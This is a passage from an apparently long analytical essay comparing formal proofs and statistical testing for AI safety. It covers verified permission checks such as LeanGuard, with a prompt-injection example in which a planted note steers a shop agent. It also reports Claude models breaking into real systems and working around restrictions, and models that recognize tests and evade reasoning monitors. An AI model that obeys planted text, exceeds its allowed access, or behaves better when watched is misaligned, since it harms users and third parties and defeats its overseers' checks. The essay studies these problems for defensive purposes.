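The networks are the same in every row, but the proofs get weaker, mainly because approximation errors compound. If a proof replaces several parts of a network with approximations, each is slightly off. In the real network these errors mostly cancel, but unless the proof shows why, it has to allow for the worst possible combination.

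This gets much worse as models get deeper. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to generate such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the first one's internal activity as a set of features. The proof bounds the error at each layer by K times the error at the previous layer, plus whatever the new layer adds. If K were 3 and each layer added 0.01, the bound after twelve layers would be about 2,657, which is too large to be useful. The researchers worked mainly with a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. They got meaningful bounds within single layers but none for the whole model.

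These proofs have been more useful for checking explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier papers had explained such networks in different ways, but neither explanation led to a useful bound on accuracy. Using their own explanation, Wu and colleagues proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of their networks, about three times faster than trying all 14,400 inputs. In related work, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explained a layer that earlier researchers had left unexplained in networks that add numbers. All these networks are small enough to test on every input, so nobody needed the proofs to replace testing.

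### Proofs about parts of larger networks

Interpretability researchers often try to find a circuit, the part of a network responsible for some behavior. They usually remove components and check on sample inputs that the rest still gives nearly the same output. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used the verifier α,β-CROWN to check this over whole regions of inputs. They studied four small vision networks, including one trained on the TaxiNet task. Circuits found by sampling stayed close to the full network's output across the whole region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the network. Circuits found with the verifier did so in every case and were only slightly larger, but finding one took between 3 and 50 minutes on average instead of less than a second.

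Verifiers cannot yet analyze a whole language model of practical size, so researchers have analyzed parts of one. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) worked mostly on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. People often interpret such a model through a stand-in, a network trained to imitate one of its layers using features that humans can label. A safety auditor might block a request because the stand-in's active features are about growing a pathogen. In one of the paper's examples, a slight paraphrase activates features about workplace culture instead, and the auditor would let the request through.

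Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far the stand-ins can depart from the layers they imitate. Retraining one stand-in cut its limit by about 90%. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of its 20 most active features that the feature would survive a change of wording. Part of the problem is GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changes for 21% of paraphrases that replace a single word with a synonym. The proofs also treat each layer separately. They start from a set of internal states built around sampled sentences, and nobody has proved that the earlier layers' outputs always stay within that set.

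Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied attention heads, the units that determine which earlier tokens matter at each point in a text. Earlier researchers had put two heads of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model, in the same category because both focus on repeated names. For each of 60 sentences, Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that each head would keep its focus when the numbers representing the tokens changed slightly. They succeeded in all 60 sentences for one head, but in only one sentence for the other.

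The largest changes that Zhang and colleagues certify are about 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certified regions apparently contain no other sentence that anyone could type. For deeper layers, their main results also use an error estimate from sampling, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. A result that depends on a sampled estimate is not a proof, although they call all their certificates sound and have a stricter formula as a fallback.

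### Networks with weights that a language model chose

Weights are easier to reason about when someone chose them for a purpose. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had Claude write programs that set every weight of a small network from a plain-language description, with no training. They proved that 12 of 15 such networks are exactly correct on every input in a stated range. One network validates the check digit of 16-digit card numbers, and its proof covers all 10^16 of them.

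These proofs hold for the arithmetic the network actually uses, which most neural-network verifiers don't guarantee. The weights are mostly whole numbers or short binary fractions, so every product is a multiple of some small unit. If the absolute values in a sum never add up to more than 2^24 of those units, single precision can represent every intermediate total without rounding, and the order of the additions doesn't matter. A digit classifier with a hidden switch, like the one built by Szász and colleagues, could not pass this check.

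The proofs also show where each network stops working. The day-of-week network is right for all dates from 1600 to 2399, but for any other date it still returns a weekday without warning. (It was initially wrong by a day for every date because Claude had misremembered one constant as 4 instead of 5.) The shortest-path network is right for distances up to 4,096 and reports 4,096 for anything longer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list a simple check that a caller can use to catch each kind of bad input.

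This is close to what a certification authority would want, but only because the tasks have exact answers. The researchers acknowledge that anyone who needs just the rule could use an ordinary program instead. The method cannot prove that a trained language model gives honest advice, because nobody can write that requirement as a table or a formula.

### Certificates from sampled answers

For models in use, researchers have mostly turned to statistics. *Lumos* (2025) describes the usual procedure. An engineer draws prompts at random from a stated distribution, runs the model on each, counts the acceptable answers and calculates a confidence interval for the true rate. The most common formula, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives an upper limit of about 3.7/n on the failure rate at 95% confidence if n trials produce no failures. This is slightly more cautious than the 3/n rule because it divides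 the 5% chance of error between the upper and lower limits.

If all of a thousand sampled answers are judged harmless, the test therefore supports the claim that at most 0.37% of answers are harmful. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day could produce 37,000 harmful answers daily. The interval also describes how often the judge, usually another model, labels answers harmful, which may differ from how often they are harmful. It applies only to prompts from the same distribution as the test prompts.

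A certified limit on a model's error rate can fail when the distribution of questions changes. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), a model answers only when its stated confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise passes the question on. The target was an error rate of at most 20%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Qwen2.5-7B had a certified threshold and got 10.8% of its answers wrong. When the researchers applied thresholds chosen on ARC to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-7B got 30.8% wrong. Llama 3.1-8B, which had no certificate even on ARC, got 49.6% wrong.

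Some bounds on a language model's output can be calculated from the model's own probabilities, without sampling any answers. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) fixes one prompt and treats the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. Suppose the model starts its answer with "Sure" 2% of the time, and then gives dangerous instructions in 10% of those cases. At least 0.2% of all answers (2% × 10%) are then harmful. The method steers its search toward harmful branches but calculates each branch's probability from the original model, so the result is a true lower limit even if the search misses most of the tree.

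Dropping a safety test requires an upper limit on the probability of harm, which is much harder to obtain than the lower limit that can justify rejecting a model. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) calculates an upper limit for a single prompt by counting every unexplored branch of the tree of possible answers as harmful. If the explored branches account for 70% of the probability, and 0.2% is harmful, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.2% to 30.2%. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens, so the unexplored part of the tree will often be large.

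### A permission check that assumes nothing about the model

It is possible to prove something about an agent's actions without analyzing the model at all. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, put a program between an agent and its tools. The program compares every proposed action with a written policy and runs only those that the policy allows. Sankar and colleagues wrote the program and the policies in the proof system Lean, and proved that the program allows an action only if

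*some rule permits it, every requirement that applies is met, no prohibition applies, and no rule failed to evaluate*

Here the verified model M is the checking program, and the specification S is the policy. The language model is part of the environment, and the assumptions E do not constrain its behavior. The theorem would still hold if a random text generator or an attacker replaced the language model.

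Suppose a customer of an online shop wants to exchange an item for a more expensive one. While looking up the order, the agent reads a note planted by an attacker. The note says that the customer has already approved the exchange and that the difference should go on a certain gift card, which belongs to the attacker's scheme. The agent believes the note and requests the exchange. The program then consults its own sources:

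| Requirement | Source | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The order belongs to this customer | The shop's database | Yes |
| The gift card is on the customer's account | The shop's database | No |
| The customer confirmed this exact exchange | The log of confirmations | No |

The program rejects the exchange request, however persuasive the note was, because it never treats text from the agent or its tools as evidence that a requirement is met. In the version that Sankar and colleagues describe, the agent then asks the customer and requests the exchange again with the right details, and the program allows it.

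The guarantee covers only actions, so the agent can still cause harm through its replies. Suppose a patient asks a medical agent whether it is safe to take penicillin, and the patient's record lists an allergy to it. If an attacker has persuaded the agent to ignore allergies, the agent can reply "yes" without calling a tool, which leaves the program nothing to check. In Sankar and colleagues' experiments, this and four other kinds of medical attack still succeeded 21% to 37% of the time with the program running. In customer service and travel, attacks that did harm through the reply succeeded 30% of the time with the program and 41% without it.

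On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, agents working without the program carried out at least 33 actions that the policy forbids, while agents working with it carried out none. The agents completed 72.7% of their tasks without the program and 70.9% when it explained its refusals, a difference that could be due to chance.

The results on DTap, a collection of attacks, are harder to interpret. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agents could only read data, not change anything, which ruled out most useful work too. A program that refuses every request would also satisfy the theorem. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely need to change anything, the program cut the success rate of direct attacks from 55.1% to 2.4% without reducing success on legitimate tasks.

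### What the permission check still needs from testing

The theorem assumes that the program receives true information about the shop's records and that every action that matters passes through the program. Unverified code supplies this information, and it failed 72 times in the τ²-bench runs. The program blocks an action when information is missing, so these failures prevented some work but did no damage. False information would be worse, because an action approved based on a false record would still comply with the theorem. In the experiments, another language model stood in for the customer's confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

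The specification needs checking as well. A language model drafted the formal policies from the companies' written rules, and people corrected the drafts. The three policies for τ²-bench contain 45 rules in 583 lines, which is short enough to read carefully. They cover only rules a program can enforce by checking actions. When another model checked the conversations against the full written policies, it still flagged 6.5% of the conversations. Some of these flags were mistakes, but others concerned requirements that the formal policy had left out.

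Someone who accepts the two assumptions can drop tests of whether the program follows its policy. They can also drop tests that only check whether some clever prompt gets a forbidden action through, since such testing could never be complete. They still have to test the confirmation screen and the code that reads the records, and check whether any action can bypass the program. These are tests of ordinary software, like the ones Matra and Airbus kept.

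AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, already offers a similar check commercially, through a gateway that blocks every tool call unless a policy allows it. The policies are written in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* quotes AWS managers as saying the company uses Lean to prove Cedar correct. According to the AWS documentation, the gateway intercepts every action that goes through it. The guarantee does not cover an agent that has another route to the same database, such as a stored password and an open network connection.

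Where the check is placed therefore matters as much as the proof. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that placement determines which operations the check can detect and which effects it can prevent. A check on tool calls receives the action as "refund order 1234", whereas a check on network traffic receives only the resulting request but is harder to avoid. General-purpose tools are difficult to check in either place. Shell commands, for example, can do almost anything on a computer, and LeanGuard refused them all because it couldn't predict their effects.

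### Guaranteed safe AI

The permission check relies on a few database records and a log of confirmations. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes something much more ambitious, which is to apply the same kind of reasoning to an AI system's effects on the world. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced from three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's surroundings behave. A *safety specification* states what must not happen. A *verifier* provides assurance that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can also be a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation.

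LeanGuard roughly fits this definition for a very modest specification. The collision-avoidance proofs also fit it, with equations of flight as the world model. Meeting the definition quickly gets harder as the specification broadens, because the world model must include every future effect relevant to safety. Proving that "the system never helps anyone start an epidemic", for example, would require modeling biology, laboratories and people.

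Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that formal verification can't work for the dangers people worry about most. Part of the argument repeats Fetzer's objection to proofs about physical machines. Dickson also thinks that living organisms and societies are too complex to model accurately, and that nobody could measure their current state well enough to apply such a model anyway. This second objection is more serious because Fetzer was writing about processors, which engineers can model and test very well.

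*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* partly answers this by arguing that the world model doesn't have to be complete, and that the detail it needs depends on the specification and on how people will use the system. Where the details are unknown, the model can allow for more possibilities than could really occur. The aircraft proofs did this successfully by allowing for a range of pilot responses. But when Julian and Kochenderfer allowed for slightly more variation, the proof failed. A cautious model of human society would have to allow for almost anything. The reply therefore works for systems with narrow jobs but doesn't address Dickson's main examples.

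Safety is also hard to specify. Participants in the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* gave definitions that ranged from never exceeding a speed limit to "bad things do not happen". They agreed that safety depends on context, since a robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of somebody who needs care. The definition of guaranteed safe AI allows for several specifications at once, which would help if people disagreed about which one was right, but not if all of them omitted the same danger.

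The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to the idea in 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a programme led by Dalrymple. The programme aimed to build tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs about them, then to try the tools in particular industries. This order is sensible because an industry such as power supply already has equations and agreed safety limits.

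### Simulations that were connected to the internet

In 2026, several AI systems acted in environments that differed from what their developers had assumed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

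A proof that the tests could do no harm outside the laboratory would almost certainly have assumed that the models could reach only simulated machines. Because that assumption was false, the break-ins would have happened even if the proof had been flawless. Ariane 5 failed in a similar way.

A small program inside the simulation could easily have tested this assumption by trying to contact an outside address every few minutes, and stopped the experiment if it got an answer. Intel's engineers did much the same when they turned each of their environment constraints into a checker. A proof would have helped mainly because somebody would have had to write the assumption down.

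A permission check like LeanGuard would have prevented the break-ins only if all network traffic had gone through it. That is uncertain, because a configuration error can open a route around the check as easily as it can open one to the internet. The network itself has to force all traffic to go through the check, for example by having no physical connection to anything else.

The models' conduct makes the assumption harder to rely on. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported further cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

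In a metro or a processor, an environment assumption usually fails by accident, so a long record without violations is reassuring. An agent that looks for ways around obstacles will find an unguarded route much sooner than an accident would expose it. The 3/n rule then puts the upper limit on the violation rate too low, because the next agent may search harder than any that produced the record. Engineers have to test the boundaries around an agent as they would against a human intruder.

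### Models that recognize tests

The incidents also count against testing, since the tests did the damage. Another problem, which proof appears to avoid, is that a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better than it will in use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

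Testers used to be able to look for such awareness in the reasoning a model writes out before answering. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

A statistical certificate can understate how often a model gives harmful answers if the model recognizes tests. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time in ordinary use but none when it recognizes a test, and that it recognizes 90% of tests. Out of a thousand test prompts, only the hundred or so it doesn't recognize can produce a harmful answer. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In that case the certificate would put the harmful rate at no more than 0.37%, well below the true 1%. If the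 model recognizes every test, adding prompts doesn't help. The interval is calculated correctly, but the test answers are not a representative sample of what users will get.

A theorem about all inputs would cover those that look like tests and those that don't, which explains much of the current interest in proof. Existing proofs are much more limited. Gross and colleagues' bounds on overall accuracy concern transformers with about 8,300 weights, and the proofs about GPT-2 cover single layers or changes too small to alter a word. Because the case for substitution depends on how proof compares with testing, a proof about a language model's weights looks better when tests become less convincing, even though it is still too weak to rely on. If neither proof nor testing can support a claim of safety, the reasonable response is to give the model less power to do harm.

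Proof becomes more legitimate for permission checks when a model can tell that it is being tested, because theorems about these checks assume nothing about the model. Most of the remaining tests are of databases, confirmation screens and network connections, which behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them. Tests that use a model as the attacker are an exception, because a capable model that recognizes the exercise may hold back and make the check seem stronger than it is. Human testers and direct inspection of every route to the outside avoid this problem, but they may miss routes that the model would have found.
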